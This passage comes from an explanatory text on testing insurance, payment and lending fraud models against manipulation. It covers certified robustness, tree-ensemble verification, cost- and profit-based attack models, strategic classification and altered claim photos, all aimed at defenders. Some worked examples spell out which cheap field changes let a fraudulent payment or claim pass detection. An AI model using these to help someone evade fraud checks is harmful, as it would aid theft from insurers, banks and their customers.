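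The paper also cites an experiment in which networks trained on attacked pictures classified such pictures more accurately than unaltered ones. It explains that the attack used the true label to build each alteration, so the network could learn to recognise the alteration. Robust accuracy can therefore exceed ordinary accuracy, but such a result is a reason to suspect the test.

A weaker version of the claim does hold for insurers. If nobody discovers the frauds that pass the model, the insurer's records list them as honest. In the example with 100,000 claims, the only recorded mistakes are then the 990 false alarms, so recorded accuracy is 99.01%. An attack that lets every fraud through leaves that figure unchanged, and the insurer would notice only that its investigators had stopped finding fraud.

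### Distance to the nearest flip

Robust accuracy at a budget of 0.1 counts a claim that flips at 0.11 and a claim that flips at 5 as equally safe. The smallest flipping distance avoids this by measuring how far each record is from a different decision. For a record $x$ with the correct label $y$,

$$r^* = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_\infty \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x+\delta) \neq y$$

If the tester knows $r^*$ for every correctly classified record, they can compute robust accuracy at any budget by counting the records whose $r^*$ exceeds it. An average distance is less useful because it can hide records that are easy to flip. If eight detected frauds are each 0.5 standard deviations from a flip and two are 0.01 away, the average is 0.40, even though two of the ten could pass with almost no change.

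The distance also has no meaning outside the model's own units. Dyrmishi and colleagues found 12 studies that reported such distances for their altered records, but none that discussed what the distances meant for the records' plausibility.

For most models, nobody can calculate $r^*$ exactly in reasonable time, so testers estimate upper and lower bounds. An attack gives an upper bound. If it flips a claim by moving its fields by 0.2, then $r^*$ is at most 0.2, though a better attack might find a flip at 0.05. A verification algorithm gives a lower bound by proving that no change smaller than, say, 0.03 can flip the claim. In this example, $r^*$ lies between 0.03 and 0.2.

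Attacks and verifiers together put bounds on robust accuracy. Suppose an insurer tests 700 detected frauds at a fixed attack budget. An attack flips 140 of them, and a verifier proves that 490 cannot flip. The remaining 70 are undecided because neither the attack nor the proof succeeded. True robust accuracy on these frauds is therefore between 70% and 80%. A firm that has only run attacks would report 80%, although that is the best case. Researchers call the 70% figure verified or certified accuracy.

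### A certificate for the linear fraud score

For a linear score, the proof takes one line. If every field can move by up to $\epsilon$, the score can fall by at most $\epsilon$ times the sum of the sizes of the weights. The false claim in the 100-field example has log-odds of 0.3, and its 100 weights of 0.05 add up to 5. The smallest flipping distance is

$$r^* = \frac{0.3}{\sum_i |w_i|} = \frac{0.3}{5} = 0.06$$

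The claim stays flagged under any attack that changes each field by less than 0.06 standard deviations. DeepFool found an alteration of exactly this size that removes the flag, so the upper and lower bounds are equal.

The guarantee covers much less than it seems to. Suppose the claim form also asks about witnesses, and the model adds 0.25 to the log-odds for "none", adds 0.10 for "a passenger" and subtracts 0.10 for "an independent witness". The claimant answered "none", so his log-odds of 0.3 already include the 0.25. If he invents an independent witness, his log-odds drop by 0.35 to −0.05, and the claim passes without him changing any number. If he names a passenger, they drop to 0.15, and he needs to move the other fields by only 0.03.

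Adding the witness columns to the calculation would not solve this, because a budget of 0.06 lets a one-hot column rise only from 0 to 0.06, while a real change of answer takes it from 0 to 1. The tester has to recalculate the distance for every answer the claimant could give.

The certificate also applies to only one version of the model and one threshold. If the insurer raises the threshold to log-odds of 0.2 because investigators are busy, the distance shrinks to 0.1 / 5 = 0.02. If the insurer sets the threshold at the 200th-highest score, it changes with the other claims submitted that month, so a certificate for a fixed threshold no longer holds.

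### Proofs for tree ensembles

*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) explains how to certify boosted trees and random forests, starting with a single tree. Each leaf (an end point of the tree) covers a box, which is a range of values for every field. The algorithm measures the distance from the record to each box whose decision differs from the record's own, and keeps the shortest distance.

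A decision tree might classify a driver as standard if he declares at most 10,000 miles a year or if his car is at most five years old, and as high-risk otherwise. One driver declares 10,050 miles and has an eight-year-old car. He would be classified as standard if he declared 50 fewer miles, a change of 0.0125 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 4,000 miles. He would also be classified as standard if his car were three years newer, a change of 0.75 standard deviations if the standard deviation is four years. The smallest change that flips his classification is therefore 0.0125 standard deviations. The time needed to find this distance grows in proportion to the size of the tree, so a single tree is easy to certify exactly.

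An ensemble is much harder, because the score depends on one leaf from every tree. An ensemble of 200 trees with eight leaves each has more than 10¹⁸⁰ combinations. Most are impossible, since one record can reach a set of leaves only if all their boxes overlap. But the general problem is NP-complete, which means no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

A faster method assumes the worst reachable leaf in each tree and adds up the effects. Suppose a driver declares 11,000 miles, has log-odds of 0.3 of being high-risk, and could shift the mileage by 1,500 either way. One tree lowers the log-odds by 0.25 if the mileage is below 10,000, and another lowers them by 0.20 if it is above 12,000. The method subtracts both and gets −0.15, so it cannot certify the decision. But no mileage is both below 10,000 and above 12,000, so the log-odds can fall only to 0.05 and the decision is safe.

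Chen and colleagues avoid many of these false alarms by combining trees in small groups, discarding leaves that do not overlap, and then merging the groups. The tester can stop at any point and still have a valid, though less precise, lower bound. On an ensemble of 200 trees for handwritten digits, their method took 12.6 seconds per picture, compared with about ten minutes for an exact method. It certified 78% of the test pictures at a budget of 0.2. That ensemble had been trained for robustness, however, and an insurer's ordinary model would probably do worse.

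*Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (2019) describes VeriGB, an exact tool that either proves a decision is robust or returns a record that flips it. In tests on three public datasets, a model's confidence in a decision was a poor guide to robustness, so an insurer cannot assume that claims with very high fraud scores are the hardest to disguise. In the same tests, models with shallower trees tended to be more robust than models with deeper trees, even when their accuracy was similar.

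*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports running times between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending largely on the dataset, and exponential growth as models get larger. Boosted trees were about ten times faster to verify than random forests. A firm can choose a model that is easier to verify. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (2020) notes that exact answers are practical for boosted stumps, which are trees with a single split. But a sum of stumps scores each field separately, so late notification adds the same amount to the score whether the policy is new or old. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) keeps deeper trees but restricts how they may overlap, so that the best attack on the ensemble can be found by attacking each tree separately.

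Recent work on lending suggests that certification need not be slow. *CERBO* (2026) concerns recourse, the changes that would get a refused applicant approved. Its certifier took a median of 7.8 milliseconds per person on standard boosted-tree models with up to 1,000 trees. Recourse is a different problem from attack, so a fraud team would have to measure how long certification takes for its own problem.

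The box method can use a different budget for each field, which is useful for insurers. A tester could allow mileage to range from 6,000 to 14,000, hold the policy's age fixed, and repeat the check for each possible job title. The guarantee would then cover lies that an applicant could tell. It would also cover impossible records, such as loans with the wrong instalment, so it would be stricter than necessary. If the proof fails, the tester should check whether the record that flips the decision is feasible.

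### AURORA's single score

Firms often want a single number. AURORA is an open-source tool that runs several attacks on a tabular model and combines the results into a score from 0 to 100. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, calculate it as

$$\text{score} = 100 - \frac{\text{ASR}_{adj} + \text{MR}_{adj} + \text{AD}}{3}$$

All three scores are percentages. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of targeted attacks that produce the class the attacker wanted. The misclassification rate (MR) is the share of predictions that the attack changes, in any direction. An insurer can calculate MR without knowing which old claims were false, but it also counts honest claims that move to "investigate". Attack deterioration (AD) is the fall in accuracy as a percentage of the original accuracy.

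The subscript "adj" marks a discount for large changes. AURORA measures distance by adding the straight-line distance in the scaled number fields to the number of one-hot columns that changed. It compares the result with a tolerance

$$T = 2C + \sum_{j} |\text{median}(X_j)|$$

where $C$ is the number of category fields and $X_j$ holds the unaltered values of number field $j$. Switching a category changes two columns, so the tolerance allows every category to change once. For a distance that exceeds $T$ by $x$, AURORA multiplies the success rate by

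$$\begin{cases} 1 & x = 0 \\ 1 - 0.9x/T & 0 < x \leq T \\ T/(20x - 10T) & x > T \end{cases}$$

An attack keeps its full success rate if its distance is within the tolerance, a tenth of it at twice the tolerance, and less beyond that. Invalid categories add a penalty to the distance.

In their case study on network intrusion, Silva and colleagues attacked a boosted-tree model with two numeric and two categorical fields, using 1,000 records of network traffic. Without data rules, a targeted HopSkipJump attack succeeded every time, but its typical distance was 145.6 against a tolerance of 4.02. AURORA cut the success rate to 0.14%, which is sensible because an untargeted version of the attack had put values as high as 247,739 into columns that should hold only 0 or 1.

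| Attacks used | Score averaged over all attacks | Score for the most effective attacks |
|---|---|---|
| With data rules | 65 | 13 |
| Without data rules | 83 | 73 |

AURORA labels scores of 20 or less "not robust", 61 to 80 "robust", and above 80 "very robust". The same model can therefore be labelled "very robust" with a score of 83 or "not robust" with a score of 13. Silva and colleagues present the 83 as a warning about unsuitable attacks, and the 13 is clearly the score to act on.

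Some of the gap comes from the formula. If an attack produced only absurd records, AURORA would discount two-thirds of the deduction almost completely. It does not discount the remaining third, which is for attack deterioration, so the score could never fall below about 67 and the model would always count as "robust".

The averages also include an attack called ZOO, which estimates the gradient from small changes in the model's output. ZOO changed no decisions, probably because a tree model's output doesn't change between splits, so including it improves the model's grade. Recalculating the robustness score from the published results without ZOO lowers it from 65 to about 54, which AURORA labels "moderately robust".

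For insurers, the discount raises a harder problem, because a large change may be implausible or may simply earn the claimant more. Suppose a claimant raises a repair bill from €4,800 to €12,000. If one standard deviation is €1,500, the distance is 4.8. In a model with one category field and medians that add up to 0.1, the tolerance is 2.1. If an attack always succeeded and its typical distance were 4.8, AURORA would reduce its success rate from 100% to about 6%. An equally successful attack that added €150 to each bill would keep its 100% rate, although it would earn the claimant far less.

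An investigator might well question a €12,000 bill for a scratched door, but the distance alone does not show whether anyone would. A penalty for the size of a change does less harm when the attacker is disguising network traffic, because a bigger change than necessary gains the attacker nothing, whereas inflating a claim further brings a larger payout. Insurers using AURORA should also look at the undiscounted success rate for feasible records, and judge plausibility by asking investigators or checking the documents behind the claim.

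### Why firms still need standard scores

Standard scores have a practical advantage over estimates of fraud losses because the tester does not have to guess at attackers' finances. A bank may not know what a stolen card costs, how many cards a thief has, or how much he fears prosecution, but it can still measure how many detected frauds a fixed attack causes the classifier to miss. Another team with the same data, model and settings should get nearly the same result.

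Fixed tests also make results comparable. Zeng and colleagues say two public benchmarks for image models, RobustBench and ARES, showed the value of a common procedure, and TabularBench provides one for neural networks on tabular data. Within a firm, the most useful comparison is between versions of one model. An insurer can keep the same 700 detected frauds, mutable fields and budget, and run the attack after each retraining. If recall under attack drops from 55% to 35% while ordinary recall stays at 70%, the new version probably relies more on fields that claimants control. The team can investigate before deploying the model, even without an estimate of what the extra missed frauds would cost.

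## Measuring manipulation in money

Suppose an insurer is choosing between two fraud models and tests each on 1,000 altered false claims.

| | Altered claims that pass | Attack success rate | Value of each claim | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 10% | £500 | £50,000 |
| Model B | 20 | 2% | £20,000 | £400,000 |

Model B's attack success rate is a fifth of Model A's, but its losses are eight times as large. If fraudsters submit claims in these proportions, an insurer that chose by success rate would pick Model B and lose more money.

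The money figure is less precise than the rate because Model B's loss depends on only 20 claims. In another sample of 1,000, the model might easily let through 15 or 25, for a loss of £300,000 or £500,000. A tester can reduce this uncertainty by including a higher proportion of large claims and then weighting them back to their real share. The loss from each claim should include only money the insurer does not owe, so if someone adds £2,000 to a genuine claim of £18,000, the loss is £2,000.

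### Replacing distance with cost and gain

In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023) argue for limiting the attacker by cost rather than distance, as in the 2004 spam model of Dalvi and colleagues. Their example is a fraud detector that uses only the amount of a payment and the device that sent it. It is unclear whether switching from an Android phone to an iPhone is a bigger change than raising the amount from $200 to $201. Raising it from $200 to $2,000 is clearly a big change, so a test that allows only small changes leaves it out, even though the thief steals ten times as much if the detector accepts the payment.

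Their first objective, called cost-bounded, gives the attacker a budget in money:

$$\max_{x' \in \mathcal{F}(x,y)} \mathbf{1}[F(x') \neq y] \quad \text{such that} \quad c(x, x') \leq \varepsilon$$

Here $\mathcal{F}(x,y)$ is the set of feasible records that the attacker can reach from record $x$ of true class $y$, and $F$ is the model's decision. The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the decision is wrong and 0 otherwise. The cost $c(x,x')$ can cover changes to both categorical and numeric fields, and raising a numeric value can cost more than lowering it.

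A fixed budget still treats a $15 payment and a $2,000 payment alike. The second objective, called utility-bounded, replaces the budget with a minimum profit $\tau$:

$$u(x') = g(x') - c(x, x') \geq \tau$$

The gain $g$ is what the altered record brings in if it passes, and the utility $u$ is what remains after costs. If the alteration does not affect the gain, each record in effect has its own budget of $g(x) - \tau$, where $\tau$ is the minimum profit the attacker will accept. A thief who wants a profit of at least $50 would spend up to $150 to disguise a $200 payment and up to $1,950 to disguise a $2,000 payment.

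### Searching for a profitable alteration

Kireev and colleagues treat the search as finding a route through a graph. Each point in the graph is a feasible record, and a link joins two records that differ in one field. The length of the link is the cost of changing that field. For number fields, the tester considers only values on a grid, so a coarse grid may miss a cheap alteration. From each record $v$, the search moves to the neighbour $t$ with the largest improvement in the score per dollar:

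$$\frac{f(t) - f(v)}{c(v,t)}$$

where $f$ is the model's score for the class the attacker wants.

In an invented example, a model flags any payment with a fraud score above 0.50 and gives a fraudulent $150 payment a score of 0.70. The thief can change three fields, at the prices Kireev and colleagues assume for online payments.

| Change | Cost | Fall in fraud score | Fall per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
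| Device type | $0.10 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Email domain | $0.20 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Payment card type | $20.00 | 0.25 | 0.0125 |

The search changes the device and then the email domain, which lowers the score to 0.60. It then changes the card, the score falls to 0.35, and the payment passes. The thief has spent $20.30 and makes $129.70. He could have saved 30 cents by changing only the card, which would have lowered the score to 0.45, enough to pass. With a budget of $30, a cost-bounded test would also count the same alteration of a $15 payment as a success, although the thief would lose $5.30.

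This greedy search usually comes close to the cheapest alteration. The alterations it found cost 1.8 times as much on average as those from a slower search that always finds the cheapest one on the grid, though the median was no higher. For a few records they cost over 100 times as much, so a tester who relies on the greedy search could label as safe a record that a thief could alter for a few cents. The greedy search needs only the model's scores, so it works on boosted trees.

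### What the simulated attackers earned

Kireev and colleagues tested three datasets with a logistic regression, boosted trees and TabNet, a neural network for tabular data.

| Dataset | Task | Attacker's gain | Assumed costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwitterBot | Identify bots among 3,400 accounts | Number of followers | Darknet prices for accounts, likes and retweets |
| IEEE-CIS | Detect fraud among about 600,000 payments | Payment amount | $0.10 to $20 per field |
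| HomeCredit | Predict default among 300,000 home-loan applicants | Loan amount | $0.10 for the day of application, up to $10,000 for each step in an outside credit score |

The search ran first with fixed budgets and then under the rule that the attacker must not lose money. The table gives the share of correctly classified records whose classification the attack changed, averaged over the models.

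| Dataset | Smaller budget | Larger budget | Cost no higher than gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 45.3% ($10) | 56.6% ($30) | 56.2% |
| TwitterBot | 80.2% ($1,000) | 85.4% ($10,000) | 21.6% |

For the bots, a test with a $1,000 budget finds almost four times as many attacks as would be profitable. For the payments, the $30 budget and the profit rule give almost the same result. A fixed budget can therefore be a good or bad guide to profit, and a firm cannot tell which without valuing each record. The 45.3% figure is also more alarming than a $10 budget suggests, because the attacker could spend at most 30 cents. A new card costs $20, so the attacker could change only the device and the email domain.

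The payment attack flipped TabNet's classification of nearly every record. The average profit was $125, counting only successful attacks. The simulated thief can check scores for free, unlike the card thief in FRAUD-RLA.

The HomeCredit profits, which average $400,000 to $600,000, are less credible because they count the whole loan as gain. A borrower who exaggerates his income but repays the loan gains much less than that. Even if he defaults, the lender may recover most of its money by selling the house. The assumed costs can also be too high. Raising declared income by $1 costs the simulated applicant $1, but a real applicant can declare any figure for free if nobody asks for payslips.

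Most of these tests assume that the attacker cannot change how much he stands to gain, which is wrong for a claimant who inflates a claim. Kireev and colleagues also let the thief alter the payment amount and found similar results on undefended models. But they charged him $1 for every $1 he added, so a larger payment could increase his profit only by helping to fool the model. An insurer testing for exaggerated claims should set that charge to zero.

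### A defence that treats every case alike

Adversarial training, in which a model learns from manipulated records, also needs a budget for the attacker. If the budget is the same for every record, the model is trained against equally expensive manipulation of a £500 claim and a £20,000 claim, even though the second claimant would pay far more to have the claim approved. Kireev and colleagues compared this with training in which each record's budget depends on what the attacker would gain from it.

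On the payment data, training with equal budgets also helped against thieves who cared about profit, but at the $30 budget it reduced accuracy so much that the bank would have done better to ignore the changeable fields. On the loan data it barely helped, and one model, trained with a budget of 4,000, let the attacker make more profit than an undefended model did. This is probably because training discouraged the model from relying on fields that cost less than 4,000 to change, so it relied more on expensive ones such as outside credit scores. In this dataset, each improvement to a score costs $10,000, which the applicant pays to someone with a good rating for sharing their credit. That is more than the attacker in training could spend, but a small expense for someone who wants a loan of 500,000.

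Training with gain-based budgets gave better protection against profit-seeking attackers at the same accuracy, and also helped against attackers with a fixed budget. On the loan data, a version that counted only profits above a million cut the attack's success by 40% without reducing accuracy. The method needs gradients, so it does not apply directly to boosted trees. The finding that equal treatment can do harm comes from one dataset with roughly estimated costs, so it does not show how often this happens.

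### The chance of being caught

An attacker who might be caught has more to lose than the cost of the alteration. Kireev and colleagues suggest subtracting the expected loss from the gain, but their experiments do not do this. Let $p$ be the chance that an altered claim passes, $G$ the gain, $c$ the cost of preparing it and $L$ the loss if the claimant is caught. If every claim that fails leads to that loss, the expected profit is

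$$pG - (1-p)L - c$$

and the claimant makes money on average only if

$$p > \frac{L + c}{G + L}$$

If an attempt gains £2,000 when it passes, costs £100 to make and loses £3,000 when caught, more than 62% of attempts must pass to make a profit (3,100 / 5,000). Someone who uses a stolen identity and loses nothing more if caught breaks even at 5% (100 / 2,000).

Suppose a test finds that half of such claims pass. The claimant using his own name would lose £600 on average, while the identity thief would make £900. If the insurer improves the model so that only 30% pass, the claimant is still deterred, but the thief still makes £500 per attempt on average. The better model saves the insurer money on each thief, but the fraud remains profitable. An insurer that wants to stop identity thieves may do better to check identities, which raises $c$ and makes it harder to file a second claim.

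Not every failed attempt leads to a penalty, since an investigator may just refuse the doubtful part of a claim. If only a third of failures cost the claimant £3,000, the average loss per failure is £1,000 and the break-even point falls to 37%. The chance of success $p$ must also cover the whole process, including fixed rules and human review. A claimant with one attempt will act on his own guess of $p$, which may be far from the tested rate.

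### Money stolen and time to detection

Fraud on a bank or shopping account consists of many payments, so the loss depends on which payments pass and how long the fraud lasts. Doytshman, Momiyama and colleagues (2023), in *FRAUDability*, measured both for thieves who had taken over customers' accounts on a real e-commerce platform. They had about 3.2 million purchases from 2010 to 2012 and used the 6,405 customers with at least 30 purchases. For $N$ accounts,

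$$\text{money stolen} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j} (1 - X_{i,j}) \, K_{i,j}$$

where $K_{i,j}$ is the amount of the $j$-th fraudulent payment on account $i$, and $X_{i,j}$ is 1 if the detector catches it and 0 if not. The detector examines purchases in runs of ten, so it may catch a fraud only after several later purchases have put it in context. Time to detection is the number of purchases that pass before this happens, and a fraud that it never catches counts as 10.

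The simulated thieves used four strategies. They chose payments at random, predicted the customer's next amount and copied it, or followed the gradient of a substitute detector, either to delay detection or to steal as much as possible. The table shows the results for accounts chosen at random.

| Strategy | Payments undetected | Time to detection | Money stolen per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random payments | 24.3% | 2.40 | €215 |
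| Predicted next amount | 36.0% | 3.55 | €245 |
| Late detection | 92.8% | 9.21 | €2,532 |
| Maximum profit | 87.4% | 7.18 | €2,747 |

More payments got through in the late-detection attack, but more money was stolen in the maximum-profit attack. A bank that ranked attacks by success rate would therefore prepare for the one that loses it less money.

Doytshman and colleagues also predicted, from each customer's past purchases, how much a thief could steal from the account. When the thief who made random payments targeted the accounts with the highest predictions, the share of undetected payments rose from 24.3% to 38.4%, while the money stolen more than doubled, from €215 to €574. With the maximum-profit strategy, the money stolen rose from €2,747 to €3,602. The abstract reports a 54% improvement in profit, which matches neither result. Customers whose purchases varied widely in size or came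 at long intervals tended to be easier targets. A bank could use the same predictions to require a second identity check on those accounts.

These amounts are useful for comparing attacks but do not predict losses. The procedure inserts one payment at a time at every possible point in a customer's history and adds up the amounts that go undetected, whereas a bank would probably close a real account after the first detected fraud. The published average detection time is 7.18, but it must be at least 8.7 if undetected payments count as 10 and 87.4% go undetected.

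Counting time in purchases also hides how long the fraud lasts. A customer who makes 32 purchases evenly over two years buys something about every three weeks, so a delay of five purchases lasts nearly four months. For someone who shops daily, it lasts less than a week. A bank should also record the delay in days and the amount lost before it blocks the account.

### When people know the rule

A firm can also plan for manipulation when it sets its rule. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe this as a game between a Jury, which publishes a classifier $f$, and a Contestant, who sees it and may change his features from $x$ to $\Delta(x)$ at a cost. The classifier gives +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. The two players try to maximise

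$$\text{Jury: } \Pr_x[h(x) = f(\Delta(x))] \qquad \text{Contestant: } f(\Delta(x)) - c(x, \Delta(x))$$

where $h(x)$ is the correct decision for the original features. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so a rejected Contestant changes his features only if that costs less than 2. The Jury moves first and chooses the classifier that will be most accurate after everyone has responded.

Suppose a lender knows that applicants who score above 50 will repay. Approval is worth £200 to an applicant, and each extra point costs £100 to obtain without making him any more likely to repay. If the lender approves everyone who scores 50, people with scores between 48 and 50 will pay to reach it. If the lender raises the threshold to 52, only people above 50 will find it worth paying to reach, and every decision is correct. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) contains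 a similar example with the same thresholds and the same result. But an applicant whose real score is 51 must now spend £100 on gaming to get a loan he would have repaid anyway, and the lender will refuse him if he does not know how to raise his score.

For many cost functions, Hardt and colleagues show how to compute a nearly optimal rule. In the simplest case, each field has a fixed price per unit, and the best rule ranks people by how much their features would cost to acquire. A field that anyone can change for free gets no weight, however well it predicts the outcome in past data. For general cost functions, they prove that even closely approximating the best rule is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) also describes the global optimum as computationally intractable.

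Strategic classification brings cost back into the test, but it usually assigns every acceptance the same value, so it would treat the £500 claims the same as the £20,000 ones. It also assumes that people know the rule and respond perfectly, which few claimants could do.

### Gaming and real improvement

Hardt and colleagues illustrate gaming with a school that prefers children from homes with many books, because such children tend to do well. Parents could buy an attic full of books that nobody reads. If the family read them and the child became a better student, the change would be genuine, like the motorist's move to a locked garage. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) notes that most early work on strategic classification considered only gaming, and credits Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019) with examining people who can genuinely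 improve.

The same rule can encourage both safer driving and manipulation. If an insurer gives a discount for gentle braking recorded by a phone app, one driver may brake earlier and have fewer accidents, while another leaves his phone at home when he is in a hurry. Both earn the discount, but only the second driver costs the insurer more than it expected. The insurer could compare later claims from drivers whose recorded braking became gentler after the discount began with claims from drivers who had always braked gently.

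In their HomeCredit test, Kireev and colleagues count any feasible alteration that flips the decision, whether or not the applicant's true risk changes. That is reasonable for measuring what the attacker gains, but a lender that used the result to estimate its losses would include some borrowers who had become safer.

### Evidence from phone users in Kenya

Lenders in several developing countries set loan limits from the way people use their phones, and borrowers have learned which habits raise the limit. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, built an app that imitated these products and tested it with 1,557 people in Kenya. Their model assumes that a person whose normal behaviour is $\underline{x}_i$ will change it to

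$$x_i^* = \underline{x}_i + C_i^{-1}\beta$$

where $\beta$ holds the weights in the decision rule and $C_i$ describes how costly each behaviour is for that person to change. People shift a behaviour further if the rule gives it more weight or if it is cheaper to change.

To measure the cost of manipulating each behaviour, the researchers paid randomly chosen participants to change one behaviour at a time, such as how many calls they made in a week. A large response to a small payment meant that the behaviour was cheap to manipulate. Participants found outgoing calls and texts easier to change than incoming ones, and texts easier than calls. The variation in the length of their calls was harder to change than the average length.

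The researchers then offered rewards of up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings to people whom the app classified as, for example, high earners. When participants learned the decision rule, the predictive performance of standard models fell by 23% on average, compared with about 8% for models that took the measured costs into account.

This is good evidence that ordinary people will manipulate a model when they know how, and that a firm can measure what it costs them. But the app paid rewards instead of lending money, so nobody took on a debt or risked prosecution. A person who sends extra texts for a small reward might not lie on a loan application.

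Björkegren and colleagues also cite a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which one of the five most common reasons for saving in digital accounts was to qualify for a larger loan. It is harder to say whether this is manipulation, since someone who builds up savings may become a safer borrower. They cite a clearer case in Colombia, where manipulation of a social programme reached the equivalent of 7% of the national health and social security budget after local officials learned the eligibility rule.

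### Is a lower bound on costs enough?

A firm seldom knows what manipulation costs an attacker. Kireev and colleagues argue that it can instead use a lower bound, a figure the true cost is certain to exceed. A model that is robust at that cost is also robust against anyone who has to pay more. Suppose a firm assumes that a false invoice costs £50 and finds that no alteration costing up to £500 gets a claim through. If the invoice really costs £80, it will still be true that no alteration within £500 gets a claim through.

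The logic is sound, but the firm also needs an upper bound on what the attacker will spend. In tests by Kireev and colleagues, an attacker with a budget of 1,000 made high profits against a model trained for a budget of 10. Under the profit rule, the firm must also avoid underestimating the attacker's gain.

The lower bound must also hold for combinations of changes. Kireev and colleagues add up the costs of changing each field, but one false accident date alters both the age of the policy and the reporting delay, and one forged invoice may support the parts, labour and total. If the tester assigns £50 to each of three fields and a single £50 invoice changes them all, the £150 estimate is three times the actual cost. A fraud ring can also reuse a forged template, which makes the second invoice much cheaper than the first.

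If a customer can type anything into a form field, the only safe lower bound on the cost of changing it is close to zero. A model that must withstand free changes to a field can hardly use that field. Kireev and colleagues measured how models perform without such fields by training them with every changeable field blanked out.

| Dataset | Accuracy with all fields | Accuracy without changeable fields | Random guessing |
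|---|---|---|---|
| TwitterBot | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% |
| IEEE-CIS | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% |
| HomeCredit | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% |

For the bots, the cautious assumption barely weakens the model, so the firm can drop the changeable fields without estimating what they cost to alter. For the home loans, it removes about two-thirds of the model's advantage over guessing. A lender in that position needs a realistic estimate of the costs, because the cautious assumption leaves it with a model it could hardly use.

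Underestimating the cost of manipulation can also hurt honest customers. In the example with the threshold of 52, suppose the lender cautiously assumes that each point costs £50 instead of the true £100. It expects people to raise their scores by up to four points, so it sets the threshold at 54. In fact they will raise them by only two, so the lender refuses everyone who starts between 50 and 52, although they would have repaid.

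For fraud, overestimating the cost of manipulation is worse than underestimating it, but may still be better than ignoring manipulation. In a simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, an ordinary model had a squared error of 3,961 once people manipulated it. A model that used the correct costs had an error of 1.9, and one that assumed costs twice as high and ignored how behaviours interact had an error of 10.8. They chose the simulation to show how badly standard methods can fail, so the size of the gap is not typical. Even in this simulation, retraining the ordinary model twice on manipulated data reduced its error to 8.4, lower than that of the model with the wrong costs, but its decisions were much worse until then.

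Another unknown may matter more than the preparation cost. The table shows the share of attempts that must pass for a false claim with a gain of £2,000 to be profitable.

| Loss if caught | Preparation costs nothing | Preparation costs £100 | Preparation costs £500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | 0% | 5% | 25% |
| £1,000 | 33% | 37% | 50% |
| £3,000 | 60% | 62% | 70% |

For a claimant who would lose £3,000, raising the preparation cost from zero to £500 raises the break-even pass rate, the share of altered claims that must pass for the fraud to break even, by only ten percentage points. At a preparation cost of £100, the rate is 57 points higher for that claimant than for one with nothing to lose. If tests show that 45% of altered claims pass, the insurer can conclude that the fraud is profitable for someone with nothing to lose and unprofitable for someone who would lose £3,000, at any of the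 three preparation costs. For claimants who would lose £1,000, profitability depends on the preparation cost, so the insurer should find out what a false invoice costs this group.

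## Testing models that read claim photographs and documents

Editing software has made false photographs and invoices easy to produce. Of the 1,000 American consumers surveyed for Verisk's *State of Insurance Fraud Study* (2026), 57% had used AI editing tools, and 44% of those users called the result "very realistic". Insurers settle many small claims from pictures that customers upload, and some use a model to read the pictures. Testing such a model with a perturbation budget, a concept from image research, covers only one of the three main ways to manipulate a claim photograph.

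### Three ways to manipulate a claim photograph

Suppose a car has a scratched door that costs £400 to repair. The claimant could change the photograph's pixels by amounts too small to see, so that the model estimates £2,500 although a person still sees only a scratch. They could also edit the photograph to show a crushed door, or generate a picture of a crash that never happened. According to Verisk's *Unveiling the art of deception in the digital age*, the industry calls an edited real photograph a "shallowfake" and an entirely generated image a "deepfake".

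| Manipulation | What a person sees | Does the model misread the picture? | Does a pixel budget cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel change too small to see | The scratch | Yes | Yes |
| Visible edit | A crushed door | No | Rarely |
| Generated scene | A crash | No | No, because there is no original |

A typical L-infinity budget lets every pixel value move by up to 8 steps out of 255. Painting in a dent might move some values by 150 steps, so the test excludes it even if the rest of the picture stays the same. Measuring straight-line distance (L2) does not solve the problem. In a picture with three million pixel values, scaled from 0 to 1, moving all of them by 8 steps gives an L2 distance of about 54. Moving 6,000 of them by 150 steps, enough for a conspicuous scratch, gives about 46. L2 therefore treats the visible damage as the smaller change, but a budget that allowed it would also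 allow many alterations that look nothing like damage.

With the visible edit, the model correctly reports that the picture shows a crushed door, but the car's door is not crushed. A test that takes its correct answers from the pictures would therefore record no error. Training the model to ignore tiny pixel changes would not help, because a better model would detect the fake damage more reliably.

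Insurers already see edits of this kind. Admiral reports AI-altered images of damaged watches. *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, shows how an AI tool can make minor car damage look much worse.

### Altered mammograms

Amerirad, Cattaneo and colleagues tested the first kind of manipulation in *Adversarial Artificial Intelligence in Insurance*, the paper in which altered mammograms make a benign tumour look malignant. They took the 116 mammograms that showed an abnormality, 64 benign and 52 malignant, from a public collection of 323, and rotated them to create more images. They trained a convolutional neural network, a common type of image model, to tell the two classes apart, and attacked it with PGD.

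The first two columns of the table give the paper's results. The third converts the budget into brightness steps, assuming pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the file stores 256 levels. The fourth is a reconstruction based on a total of 123 answers, the smallest total for which all twelve accuracies in the paper match a whole number of correct answers.

| Budget | Accuracy | Largest change in brightness steps | Correct out of 123 |
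|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.9% | 0 | 118 |
| 0.001 | 92.7% | 0.3 | 114 |
| 0.002 | 87.8% | 0.5 | 108 |
| 0.005 | 69.1% | 1.3 | 85 |
| 0.010 | 51.2% | 2.6 | 63 |
| 0.015 | 43.1% | 3.8 | 53 |

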